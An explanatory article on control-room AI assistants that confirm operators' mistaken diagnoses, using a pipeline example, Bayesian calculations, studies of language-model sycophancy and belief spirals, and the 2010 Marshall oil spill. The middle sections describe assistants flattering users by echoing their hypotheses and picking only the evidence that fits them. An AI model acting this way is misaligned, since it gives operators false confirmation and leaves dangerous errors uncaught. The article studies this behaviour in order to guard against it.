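# AI assistants that confirm an operator's mistaken diagnosis in control rooms

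## How control rooms diagnose faults and where an AI assistant comes in

A control room is a room from which operators monitor and run equipment that they mostly cannot see, such as a power grid, a pipeline network, a waterworks or a chemical plant. When something goes wrong, the operators form a working hypothesis, which is their current explanation of what has happened, and act on it. Software has long helped operators form these hypotheses, and some of it can now hold a conversation. An operator can tell it what seems to be wrong and ask whether that diagnosis is right. If the operator is mistaken and the software confirms the diagnosis anyway, the operator appears to have a second opinion, but the exchange has added no new information about the equipment.

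Researchers have studied this problem mostly in medicine and rarely in control rooms. In the medical setting, a doctor or patient brings a suspected diagnosis to a language model (software that learns from large amounts of text to write replies in ordinary language). The medical concepts apply to control rooms with some adjustment, but it is less clear whether the measured rates do.

### What operators see

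Operators get most of what they know about the plant from instruments. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates pipeline accidents, describes the usual arrangement in *Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition (SCADA) in Liquid Pipelines* (2005). A SCADA system collects sensor readings from remote sites and displays them in real time to operators, whom the pipeline industry calls controllers. Controllers use the same system to send commands to valves and pumps. Oil, gas, electricity and municipal water companies use such systems. Plains, a company that moves crude oil and natural gas liquids, says on its *Control Centers* page that its two centres receive readings around the clock, including pressure, flow, gravity (a measure of density) and temperature.

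The screens show these readings as current values and as trends, which are plots over time. An alarm sounds when a value crosses a limit. Written procedures then tell the crew what to do, but a procedure usually starts from a named condition, such as "suspected leak", and someone has to decide which condition applies.

That decision is the diagnosis, and it differs from noticing that something is wrong. A literature review for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, lists "detecting and noticing" and "understanding and sensemaking" as separate functions in running a nuclear plant, alongside decision-making, action and teamwork. Alarms mainly help with noticing, but a crew that notices everything can still misunderstand it. The NTSB undertook its 2005 study because, in several accidents, leaks had gone undetected after signs of them appeared on the controllers' screens.

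In interviews for the *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), which concerns a particle accelerator, one operator estimated that operators diagnose and solve an issue almost immediately 75–80% of the time. Other issues take them longer, and occasionally they hand one over to a machine expert. This is one person's estimate from an unusual kind of plant. If the figure is similar elsewhere, though, it is normally sensible for operators to trust their first explanation, which is part of why the habit is hard to drop when that explanation is wrong.

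### One low reading with three explanations

In an invented example, a crude-oil pipeline runs 80 km from pumping station A to station B and crosses a hill halfway. The operator restarts the pumps after a planned shutdown. Ten minutes later, a pressure transmitter just beyond the hill reads far below its normal value and an alarm sounds.

Oil may be escaping through a leak. The transmitter may have failed, in which case the pressure is fine and only the reading is wrong. Or the line may be incompletely filled, which operators call slack, because oil drained from the top of the hill during the shutdown and left a pocket of vapour that the pumps now have to fill. Automation World's *Safer Pipelines Depend on Advanced Automation*, a trade-press article about a vendor's leak-detection software, describes pipelines where elevation changes and frequent start-ups and shutdowns caused slack.

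All three explanations predict the low reading, so the operator cannot tell from the alarm which one is correct. To find out, the operator needs a discriminating check, which is a reading or test whose result would differ between two rival explanations.

| Check | Leak | Failed sensor | Slack line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading that set off the alarm | Low | Low | Low |
| A second transmitter at the same spot | Low | Normal | Low |
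| Flow in at A minus flow out at B | Above zero, and stays there | About zero | Above zero until the pocket fills |
| True pressure with pumps off and valves closed | Keeps falling | Holds | Holds |
| Suitable response | Stop pumping, close valves | Repair the sensor | Keep pumping until the line is full |

Suppose the flow meters show 500 cubic metres an hour entering at A and 400 leaving at B. A leak or a slack line would cause that gap, but a failed pressure sensor would not, so the operator can largely rule out the sensor. The operator estimates that the vapour pocket in a slack line would be 50 cubic metres. At a shortfall of 100 cubic metres an hour, the pumps should fill it in half an hour. If the gap persists after that, a slack line becomes a less likely explanation.

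Waiting half an hour is an easy check, but if the line is leaking, 50 cubic metres of oil will have escaped by then. Closing the line and watching the pressure would limit that loss, but it would also halt deliveries that the operator has only just restarted. The two remaining explanations call for opposite actions, since pumping harder is right for a slack line but makes a leak worse. Real cases can take much longer. According to the NTSB, controllers of an underwater oil pipeline off Huntington Beach, California, received the first of a series of leak alarms on 1 October 2021, and the operator's response included 14 hours of troubleshooting before the final shutdown.

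Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice and weigh evidence in favour of what one already believes. Human Factors 101's *Situation awareness*, a practitioner's guide, describes operators as looking for data that confirm or deny their assessment, and confirmation bias makes them favour the data that confirm it. In the invented case, the operator might see the pressure near station A rise and take this as a sign that the line is filling. But harder pumping can raise that pressure in a leaking line too. Experience can contribute to the same mistake by giving operators a false picture of what causes what. Control Global, a trade magazine, points out that process operators sometimes see two variables move together and wrongly conclude that one causes the other.

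Fixation is the failure to revise a diagnosis as contrary evidence builds up. For example, the flow gap is still there after half an hour, so the operator decides that the pocket must have been 100 cubic metres, not 50, and waits another half hour. That adjustment is reasonable on its own, because nobody measured the pocket. But after the third such adjustment, no meter reading can count against the explanation. Controllers held to a slack-line explanation in much this way during the 2010 pipeline rupture at Marshall, Michigan.

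### What an assistant can do

An assistant, in the broad sense, is any software that offers operators a diagnosis or advice, from a rule-based fault finder to a language model. In the invented case, it might raise an alarm because the two flow meters disagree, name a fault such as "probable leak between kilometres 40 and 48", answer the operator's questions, or recommend an action such as closing the valves. One product can do all of these.

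*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with other government agencies, nine in all, describes where AI is entering the systems that control physical processes in industrial plants. Predictive models typically work close to the process, where they alert operators to early signs of equipment trouble or supply recommendations. Language models typically work in the business systems, possibly on data exported from the plant, although vendors and researchers have begun to build conversational assistants for control rooms. The agencies hold that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants. That rule leaves room for an assistant that only answers questions, but its answers can still settle what an operator decides to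 do.

A fixed alarm computes its output only from readings, so the operator's opinion about the fault cannot bias it. A conversational assistant takes in whatever the operator types or says, which can include the working hypothesis. For example, "What could explain the low pressure beyond the hill?" contains no hypothesis, "Could this be slack after the restart?" suggests one, and "How long until the line has filled?" assumes that explanation is correct. A helpful assistant will answer the last question by dividing 50 by 100 and replying that it should take about thirty minutes. The arithmetic is right, but the operator now has a timed plan and nobody has asked whether the line is leaking.

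How much weight an assistant should give to what the operator tells it depends partly on whether the statement is an observation or an explanation. "Maintenance drained that section last night" should shift the diagnosis because it is new information about the plant, while "It's slack" should not, because it is only the operator's explanation. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026), a paper on technical troubleshooting with language models, treats a user's unverified explanation as a candidate cause to investigate, not as an observation that supports that cause. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) bases its definition of sycophancy on the same distinction. Its simulated patients push for a diagnosis without adding any clinical information, so the study counts every shift towards their belief as sycophantic.

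The rule is a little too strict for experts. An experienced operator's hunch may draw on things no sensor records, such as how this line behaved on previous restarts, and an assistant that ignored the hunch would lose that information. But the operator has usually formed the hunch partly from the readings on the screen. If the assistant reads the same values and then treats the hunch as independent evidence, it counts those readings twice.

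An assistant can also mislead without stating anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats sycophancy as biased data selection, in which the AI presents examples one would expect if the user's hypothesis were true, instead of examples drawn from the world as it is. An assistant in the pipeline control room could correctly list the recent restart, the hill and the rising pressure at station A, but leave out that the shortfall has already exceeded the estimated size of the pocket.

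### Four cases of agreement and disagreement

The operator may be right or wrong, and the assistant may agree or disagree.

| | Operator is right | Operator is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant agrees** | Correct agreement | False confirmation |
| **Assistant disagrees** | Mistaken disagreement | Justified disagreement |

The idea of false confirmation comes from *AI and XAI Second Opinion* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024), which is about doctors and responds to a dispute between medical ethicists. Kempt and Nagel had proposed using an AI as a second opinion, with no further step if it agreed with the doctor and another human opinion if it clearly disagreed. Jongsma and Sand had objected that agreement needs as much justification as disagreement, because the doctor and the AI can both be wrong. Rosenbacke and colleagues shared that worry but thought it impractical to call in another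 human every time, and preferred to decide based on the stakes and the uncertainty. The Kempt and Nagel rule would suit a control room at night, when there may be nobody else to ask. But it requires no further check when the AI and the operator agree (the top row of the table), which is when false confirmation occurs.

The medical version of the table needs adapting. *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration* (Rosenbacke, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the article, sorts cases by whether the doctor is right and whether the AI is right. A doctor and an AI that are both wrong must agree when only two diagnoses are possible, but they can disagree when there are three. For example, the operator may blame a slack line and the assistant a failed sensor while the pipe is leaking. The agree-or-disagree table counts this as justified disagreement because the operator is wrong and the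 assistant disagrees, even though the assistant is also wrong. Its objection can still help, since it may lead the operator to check the second transmitter, whose low reading rules out the assistant's explanation and makes a leak worth considering again.

In any of the four cases, the operator can still keep or change the diagnosis. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), in *Reply to* Rosenbacke and colleagues, divided the four medical cases into eight according to whether the doctor then changed the diagnosis. An operator can likewise overrule the assistant's justified disagreement, or abandon a wrong hypothesis despite a false confirmation, so counting false confirmations does not measure how many accidents occur.

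The left-hand column also matters. An assistant that repeats the operator's hypothesis whatever the data show has a deference rate of 100%. It never wrongly disagrees, and it looks faultless on every shift where the operators are right. An assistant that objects to everything never confirms an error, but it will eventually talk an operator out of closing a valve on a real leak.

### Two routes to a shared error

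When an operator and an assistant share a wrong diagnosis, one may have got it from the other, and it matters which one had it first.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking the evidence oneself. The original error is the machine's, and the operator goes along with it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the automation gave no alert, from errors of commission, where a person follows its incorrect directions. An operator makes an error of commission if he keeps pumping because leak-detection software labeled the alarm "slack line", when the flow meters on the next screen would have shown that the label was wrong.

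Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to shift its answer towards the user's stated view without evidence for the shift. An assistant can falsely confirm an operator's diagnosis because of sycophancy or because it made the same mistake independently. One way to tell which happened is to get a diagnosis from the assistant using plant data alone, without the operator's hypothesis. Suppose the operator mistakes a leak for a slack line. If the assistant names a leak when given only the data, but a slack line once told the operator's view, that view has changed its answer. If it names a slack line both times, it has made its own mistake, perhaps because it relied on the same faulty instrument as the operator.

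Most research concerns automation bias. An assistant that takes over an operator's mistaken diagnosis is a case of sycophancy, and much less work bears on it. The usual vocabulary reflects the imbalance. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of human-AI collaboration, places human errors on a spectrum from algorithm aversion, the rejection of good advice from a machine, to automation bias. Both ends describe how a person treats the machine's output, and neither describes what the person's view does to that output. (One review is an illustration, of course, and not a count of the literature.)

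Remedies for automation bias do not necessarily work against sycophancy. CISA and its partner agencies suggest training crews to validate AI output against alternative sensors. This is good advice for both problems, provided that crews also check output that matches what they already think, when they have the least reason to check.

The two tendencies can also reinforce each other. Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026), in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, describe a possible loop in which a clinician's wrong assumption shapes the model's answer, and the model's confident answer then seems to validate the clinician. Unlike a dental X-ray, control room readings can change when the operator acts on the answer. An operator who pumps harder into a leaking line may see the pressure rise and report this to the assistant as a sign that the line is filling, which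 may lead the assistant to confirm the mistaken diagnosis again.

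## What an assistant's agreement is worth as evidence

An assistant's agreement is evidence for the operator's hypothesis only if the assistant agrees with right hypotheses more often than with wrong ones. If it agrees equally often with both, an operator who hears "yes, that looks like slack" has learned nothing about the pipeline. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from new evidence, can be used to calculate from those two rates how much the agreement should raise the operator's confidence in the hypothesis.

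### Agreement from an assistant that sometimes defers

Consider an assistant that always makes an independent diagnosis, from plant data and without knowing the operator's hypothesis. Let *a* be the chance that it agrees with a right hypothesis and *f* the chance that it agrees with a wrong one. Now suppose that in a share *d* of incidents (the deference rate) it repeats the operator's hypothesis whatever the data say, and otherwise diagnoses independently as before. Its chances of agreeing become:

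P(agree | right) = d + (1 − d)a

P(agree | wrong) = d + (1 − d)f

Suppose the operator has a 20% chance of being wrong, *a* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.1. In 1,000 incidents, the operator is right 800 times and wrong 200 times. An assistant that never defers agrees with 720 of the right diagnoses and 20 of the wrong ones. So 20 of its 740 agreements are false confirmations, and the operator still has a 2.7% chance of being wrong when it agrees.

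| Deference rate | Agrees when operator is right | Agrees when operator is wrong | Chance of error after agreement | Operator errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 of 800 | 20 of 200 | 2.7% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 760 of 800 | 110 of 200 | 12.6% | 45% |
| 1 | 800 of 800 | 200 of 200 | 20% | 0% |

An operator who mistakes the half-deferring assistant for an independent one will put the risk at 2.7% when it is 12.6%, more than four times as high. The operator can't detect this error from the conversation, because the assistant's "yes" looks the same whether it considered the diagnosis or just echoed it.

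Disagreement behaves differently. The assistant never objects while it is deferring, so every objection comes from an independent diagnosis. An objection is therefore nine times as likely when the operator is wrong as when the operator is right (0.9 against 0.1), and this likelihood ratio stays at 9 for any deference rate below 1. After an objection, the chance that the operator is wrong rises from 20% to 69%, whether the assistant defers half the time or never. But the half-deferring assistant objects to only 90 of the 200 errors, where the independent one objects to 180. An operator who judged the two by the quality of their objections could not tell them apart. (How readily an assistant should object also depends on what each kind of mistake costs.)

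The problem is also hard to see in overall accuracy. If there are only two possible explanations, the independent assistant names the right one in 90% of incidents, the half-deferring one in 85% and the pure echo in 80%. The pure echo catches none of the operator's errors, yet its accuracy is only 10 percentage points below the independent assistant's.

The equations assume that the assistant defers equally often to right and wrong hypotheses. But it might defer more in confusing incidents, where operators also tend to be wrong. If it deferred 30% of the time when the operator was right and 70% of the time when the operator was wrong, the operator would still have a 16.4% chance of being wrong after the assistant agreed, even though the assistant's average deference rate would be only 38%. The likelihood ratio for an objection would also fall, from 9 to about 4.

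Philosophers have reached the same result for human experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a layperson should trust an opinion more because many experts share it, and considers a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. By Bayes' rule, a follower's agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. The same is true of a follower who agrees only 80% or 40% of the time, if they are just as likely to agree with a false opinion as with a true one. An assistant that objected to a random fifth of diagnoses would seem independent, but its agreement would still not be evidence that a diagnosis was correct.

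Nuclear engineers have used an equation of the same form since the 1980s. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) estimates how likely one human action is to fail when an earlier one has failed. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reduces its five equations to one, in which a "degree of dependence" corresponds to *d* and the action's ordinary failure probability to *f*. THERP calls a degree of 50%, the same as the half-deferring assistant's, "high dependence".

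That supports the form of the equation more than any particular number. Yang and Park point out that THERP gives no documented technical basis for its values. When they estimated the degree of dependence from student operators on a nuclear simulator, their results ranged from 20% to 100% across eight pairs of actions. Each estimate rests on only one or two trials in which both actions failed.

### The same mistake without deference

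Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, argues that errors occur in succession because the same conditions, such as stress or a confusing display, affect each of them, not because one error causes the next. Shared conditions can also lead both an operator and an assistant into error.

In the pipeline example, suppose that oil is leaking at 100 cubic metres an hour, but the flow meter at station B reads too high by the same amount, so flow in and flow out appear equal. The operator concludes that the pressure transmitter has failed, and an assistant that reads the same meter may reach the same conclusion even if the operator hasn't stated it. A procedure that attributes every low reading after a restart to slack could also mislead both, if the operator trained on it and the assistant retrieves it.

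Shared causes of this kind raise *f*. Suppose half of the operator's errors come from a source that also misleads the assistant, and the assistant agrees with 90% of those errors and 10% of the other errors. Then *f* is 0.5, and the chance of error after agreement is 12.2% even with no deference, almost the same as for the half-deferring assistant. An objection also becomes weaker evidence of error, with its likelihood ratio falling from 9 to 5. Withholding the operator's hypothesis does not help here, because the assistant makes the same mistake either way, but giving it a second transmitter to read might.

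How much errors overlap in practice is easier to measure between two language models than between a model and a person. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs drawn from 15 models judge the same true and false claims. If the two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate at which both accept the same false claim is:

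p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The correlation between the models' written answers was 0.25. Suppose the same correlation held between an operator who is wrong 20% of the time and an assistant that is wrong 10% of the time, with two explanations to choose from. Both would then be wrong in 5% of incidents, compared with 2% if their errors were independent. When they agreed, they would be wrong 6.3% of the time instead of 2.7%. The correlation might well be different for a person and a model, so this only illustrates how a modest correlation can more than double the risk that an agreed diagnosis is wrong.

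Adding a second assistant from another developer may do little to protect a control room from shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgements from their internal activity and found that pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but reduced joint acceptance of false claims only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the same activity, joint acceptance rose slightly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers. One pair with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models make fewer errors, but the errors that remain are harder to catch by comparing models.

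### What the operator knows and the assistant does not

In these calculations, the operator's opinion is only a source of error in the assistant's diagnosis, but it can also reflect information that no sensor records. The operator may know, for example, that technicians are recalibrating the transmitter beyond the hill, which would make a low reading from it much weaker evidence of a leak.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured how much contextual information helped 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays. Clinical histories, which the AI did not have, improved the radiologists' diagnoses. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, partly because they treated its output as independent of their own information. The experiment shows that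 a system can outperform most experts and still lack information that matters. It does not show that the AI would have used the histories well, because only the radiologists received them.

An assistant should therefore take the operator's reason, which it can test. Goldman allows that a second expert who listens to the first one's reasons, looks for objections and then agrees still adds evidence, because the second expert might have found the mistake. An assistant told about the recalibration could check the second transmitter at the same spot. If that one also reads low, the recalibration does not explain the alarm.

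An operator who says only "it's the transmitter", without giving a reason, is harder to deal with. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) argue in *BASIL* that a rational agent should treat even an unexplained opinion as evidence. They asked models for a probability with no opinion in the prompt, with a named third party's opinion, and with the same opinion stated as the user's own. They attribute to sycophancy the extra shift that occurred when the opinion was the user's rather than the third party's. This extra shift multiplied the odds by between about 1.07 (Claude Haiku 4.5) and about 3.2 (a very small Llama model). The tasks involved moral judgements, cultural norms and predicting how conversations would end.

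This comparison does not carry over neatly to a control room, where the operator usually knows more about the plant than a stranger would and may deserve some of the extra weight. *Pander Score* (2026), another measure of deference, avoids the problem by using questions on which users are very unlikely to have evidence that the model lacks. A test of a control-room assistant would have to account for the operator's extra knowledge, because that knowledge is a large part of the reason to consult the operator.

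Making an assistant less deferential may also make it less responsive to good information. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four frontier models multiple-choice questions along with a suggested answer that conflicted with the model's own. Half of the suggestions were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% when it came from a source described as trustworthy. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. Instructions not to be sycophantic lowered both rates. A developer who reports only that an assistant now defers less has not shown that it will still take into account an operator's report that maintenance drained the line last night.

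Shapira and colleagues also found that a user's report of what a lookup tool had returned influenced most models nearly as much as the tool's own output. If the same is true of instruments, an operator's misreading of a meter could influence an assistant almost as much as the meter's actual reading.

### Counting the same evidence twice

An assistant that combines the operator's information with its own may give the best single answer available, but its agreement is then no longer separate evidence. The operator should replace their earlier estimate with the assistant's answer rather than combine the two.

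An operator who is 80% sure of a slack line gives it odds of 4 to 1. If independent data from the assistant favour slack by 9 to 1, the combined odds are 36 to 1, which is the 2.7% chance of error from the earlier example. But if the operator mentions being 80% sure, the assistant may do this multiplication itself and reply that slack is 97% likely. An operator who takes that reply as fresh evidence and multiplies 36 by 4 again counts the first judgement twice, which raises the odds to 144 to 1 and makes the risk of error seem to be only 0.7%.

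The error is worse when the assistant has no evidence of its own. If an operator puts the odds that a diagnosis is right at 4 to 1, the assistant just repeats those odds. An operator who treats this as independent confirmation multiplies the two and gets 16 to 1. If the operator reports the new odds and the assistant repeats them, multiplying again gives 256 to 1. After two exchanges and no new readings, a 20% risk of error looks like 0.4%. Few operators would do this calculation explicitly, but one who feels surer after each "yes" is making roughly the same mistake.

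### Formal models of belief spirals

Several papers from 2026 model what happens when such exchanges continue. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* assumes a user who updates by Bayes' rule but does not know that the assistant picks its examples to fit the user's hypothesis. The paper proves that an exchange leaves the user's belief unchanged on average, although individual users become more and more certain. If there are only two explanations, an operator who starts out 80% sure of slack therefore has an 80% chance of eventually becoming certain of slack and a 20% chance of becoming certain of the rival explanation, whether or not the pipe is leaking.

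In the paper's test of the idea, 557 people tried to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6 over three rounds with a chatbot. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Among people who used an ordinary chatbot, 5.9% found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5 points on a 100-point scale. Among those shown random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% found it, and average confidence fell by 57 points. The task was abstract, with little at stake, and the random group had the most people who left without giving a final confidence rating.

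Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated conversations between a user and a chatbot about a yes-or-no question. The user starts out 50% sure of each answer. In each round, the user states an opinion, chosen at random with probability equal to their current belief in it. The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the truth 60% of the time. It then either reports one of them at random or, with a probability that varied by setting, says whatever best supports the user's stated opinion, true or not. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer.

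This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened half the time with one that was always sycophantic, and the increase was already significant when only a tenth of the replies were sycophantic. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the rate but did not bring it down to the impartial level, because the chatbot could still be selective about which truths it reported. Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic did much better. They were most vulnerable to moderate sycophancy, since they could detect and discount the extreme kind. They found the slant harder to spot when the chatbot reported only facts.

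The finding about true statements applies to control rooms too, but the rates do not. The simulated user learns about the world only through the chatbot, while an operator can look at other screens and will see whether the line fills. Few incidents also allow 100 rounds of conversation. But in this model, an operator who starts out 80% confident would need only eight more confirming than opposing replies to reach 99%. Most operators would probably name the leading explanation every time, which gives a sycophantic assistant the same opinion to confirm.

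Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026) extend this model in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, describing belief as a system that can settle into either of two stable states, one of them delusional. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) looked for similar feedback in real chat logs and found that a statistical model in which the person and the chatbot influence each other explained the logs better than one in which only the person influences the chatbot. The logs came from people with delusions, many of whom believed that the chatbot was sentient, so they are weak evidence of how often a trained operator would spiral.

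Experimental evidence also weighs against expecting a spiral by default. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make choices in 30 tasks, including investing and forecasting. Their chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, but people who leaned in opposite directions still ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people without a chatbot. A more sycophantic version weakened this effect but did not leave people further apart than having no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it, while still learning from the rest of the answer.

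Discounting would also help an operator. An operator who knew that the assistant deferred half the time could work out the 12.6% risk and avoid overconfidence. But in every 1,000 incidents, the assistant would still fail to catch 90 errors that it would have caught had it never deferred.

The way operators check answers may encourage deference. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, analyse a company that wants its model to look as reliable on the user's topic as it is on the topics the company advertises. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company does best by shifting some answers towards what the user already believes, even though nobody rewards agreement itself. If users check every answer at the same rate, the company does best by exaggerating how far its answers depart from their expectations, though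 it exaggerates less when checks are more frequent. This is a proof about an idealised company, not evidence of what any developer does. Still, a control room that investigates only the assistant's objections creates the same incentive for deference, and could weaken it by also checking a random sample of the assistant's agreements.

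## Accident reports: wrong explanations that survived contrary evidence

Accident investigators can sometimes use alarm logs, pressure records, telephone recordings and interviews to reconstruct nearly everything a crew saw and said while it held a wrong diagnosis. One of the fullest of these records covers the rupture of an oil pipeline at Marshall, Michigan, in July 2010. Although no AI was involved, the control centre had specialists whose job was to tell operators what the leak-detection alarms meant, much as a diagnostic assistant would. Their answers helped a mistaken explanation persist for 17 hours.

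### The first alarms at Marshall

Line 6B, a pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge, carried crude oil 293 miles from Griffith, Indiana, to Sarnia, Ontario. Operators ran it from Edmonton, Alberta. On the evening of Sunday 25 July, they were shutting it down for a planned ten-hour pause. The NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) puts the rupture at 5:58 p.m., in the last minute of the shutdown, 0.6 miles beyond the pumping station at Marshall. Three alarms appeared almost at once, and the station shut down automatically. Within the same few seconds, the operator sent the station its scheduled stop command. Pressure falls when pumps stop, so the shutdown seemed to account for the readings.

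Stronger evidence came five minutes later, at 6:03, when Enbridge's leak-detection software, the Material Balance System, raised the type of alarm that indicates the largest leaks. The software used a hydraulic model to calculate the expected flows and pressures along the line, and it raised an alarm when the meter readings differed too much from them. The NTSB's earlier *Control Room and Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition Group Chairman Factual Report* (2012) gives the threshold for the 6:03 type of alarm as roughly 50 cubic metres of missing oil in five minutes.

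Enbridge did not train its operators to interpret this software, so a shift lead passed the alarm to the analyst on duty. The analyst called the operator and blamed column separation (a slack line). The operator replied that the gap was surely at Marshall and would probably stay there until the restart. The analyst agreed, and neither investigated further. Enbridge's flowchart told analysts to examine the pressure and flow trends before concluding that the cause was column separation, and the NTSB found that those trends showed enough signs to confirm the leak.

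The alarm soon cleared by itself. The software compares flows, so the alarm clears when the oil stops moving, whether or not the pipe is leaking. But the operator and a colleague at the next console told investigators that they stopped worrying about the low pressure once the alarm had cleared.

A new shift took over at about 8 p.m. Enbridge required a verbal handover but not a written one. The outgoing operator said he had mentioned the alarms, and the incoming operator said he had not. The incoming operator knew that the pumping station at Niles, upstream of Marshall, was out of use while an inspection tool waited to pass through, so he expected a difficult restart with low pressures. On his account, he began the night with an explanation for the trouble to come but without knowing about the alarms, the main evidence against it. The pressure at Marshall stayed at zero all night.

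### Two restarts into a broken pipe

The night operator restarted the line at 4:04 a.m., and the leak alarm returned within eight minutes. He called the new analyst, who asked whether he had column separation, and he said he did. The analyst then noticed that nobody had entered the closed valves at Niles into the software, an omission that could produce extra signs of column separation. This gave the crew a valid reason to distrust the software, in addition to their mistaken belief that column separation had set off the alarm.

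At 4:24 the operator told the colleague receiving oil at Sarnia that either the previous shift had drained the line or it was leaking. Enbridge required a crew that could not resolve a suspected column separation within ten minutes to shut the line down, close the valves and send someone to look for a leak. The company had adopted this limit after an accident in March 1991, when staff at the Edmonton control centre pumped oil into a ruptured pipeline at Grand Rapids, Minnesota, for more than an hour and spilled 1.7 million gallons. They had attributed the signs of the rupture to column separation and instrument error.

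Nineteen years later, the same explanation made the rule ineffective. An operator produced a draft procedure for starting up into a "known" column separation. Under it, the ten minutes began only after the crew had pumped for as long as it should take to fill the gap, which a shift lead estimated at about 20 minutes. The crew did not know that it had an ordinary column separation, but it had to assume so to use the procedure, which then allowed it to keep pumping.

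By about 5 a.m. the operator was pumping 396,000 gallons an hour towards Marshall, and Sarnia had received 71,062 gallons since the restart. The crew shut the line down at 5:03. At 6:35 a shift lead rang the on-call supervisor and brought the analyst into the conversation. The transcript gives the crew's own figures in cubic metres (one is about 264 US gallons):

| Quantity | Cubic metres |
|---|---|
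| Oil the crew thought had drained out during the shutdown | 632 |
| Oil pumped in during the restart | 1,600 |
| Oil taken out at the far end | 270 |
| Oil left to explain | 1,330 |

The gap could account for less than half of the missing oil. The supervisor asked whether the volume was larger than usual. The analyst answered that the column separation was severe and that the rest of the oil had gone into filling and pressurising a long stretch of pipe. This answer explained away the discrepancy, as doubling the estimated size of the vapour pocket did in the invented pipeline example.

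The supervisor thought they could either treat the alarms as a leak or try again. The shift lead asked the analyst whether the leak alarm was valid, and the analyst called it "false" because the software was unreliable during column separation. Enbridge's procedures allowed the crew to resume pumping after a false alarm. Later in the same call, the shift lead said they had either packed the oil into the line somewhere or "put it on the ground". The supervisor still told them to try again.

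The terminal operator at Sarnia, who could watch the line on his own display, reacted with disbelief. He told investigators that he had raised the possibility of a leak with both shift leads and the analyst, that the analyst dismissed it, and that he was busy and let the matter drop. The second restart began at about 7:20 and lasted half an hour. The pressure just beyond Marshall never rose above 4 pounds per square inch, although it had reached 486 before the rupture. While shutting the line down again before his shift ended, the night operator remarked that it looked like a leak and that something felt wrong.

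The two restarts pumped 683,436 gallons into the broken pipe, which was 81% of the 843,444 gallons that escaped. A correct diagnosis at any time during the ten-hour pause would have prevented most of the spill.

### How the error came to light

The operator on the next shift had taken no part in the diagnosis, and the volumes he heard about at the handover made no sense to him. He looked back through the pressure record to the shutdown of the previous evening and saw the pressure at Marshall collapse. The night crew had reviewed the same record, but only as far back as the 4 a.m. restart, when the pressure was already zero and there was no fall left to see. (Simulator experiments have also examined whether a fresh viewpoint helps.)

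At 10:16 a shift lead told a regional manager that pressures had dropped to zero at shutdown and asked whether to send someone to walk the line. The manager thought a computer or instrument fault was more likely than a rupture, and argued that if the pipe had ruptured, someone would have smelled the oil and phoned. The manager agreed to a third restart.

People had been calling for 13 hours, but they had called 911 rather than Enbridge. The first caller, at 9:25 the previous evening, reported a very strong smell of natural gas or perhaps crude oil. Firefighters found nothing, but their gas detector probably would not have picked up the oil unless they were very close to it. Seven more calls followed, and dispatchers told callers that the fire department had already investigated. The lack of calls to Enbridge was weak evidence that the pipe was intact, because nobody in the Edmonton control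 centre had checked where a worried resident would call. At 11:17 a.m., a gas utility worker called the control centre to report oil in a creek, and operators began closing the valves within a minute.

An electrician also walked round the Marshall station that morning looking for oil and reported that it was dry, but the rupture was more than half a mile away. The search could have revealed a leak inside the station, but it gave almost no evidence about whether the problem was column separation or a leak elsewhere on the line.

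### How the diagnosis discredited the evidence against it

The crew used their diagnosis of column separation to dismiss a correct alarm from the software. Their reasoning was circular. They attributed the alarm to column separation, then discounted it as evidence of a leak because they considered the software unreliable during column separation.

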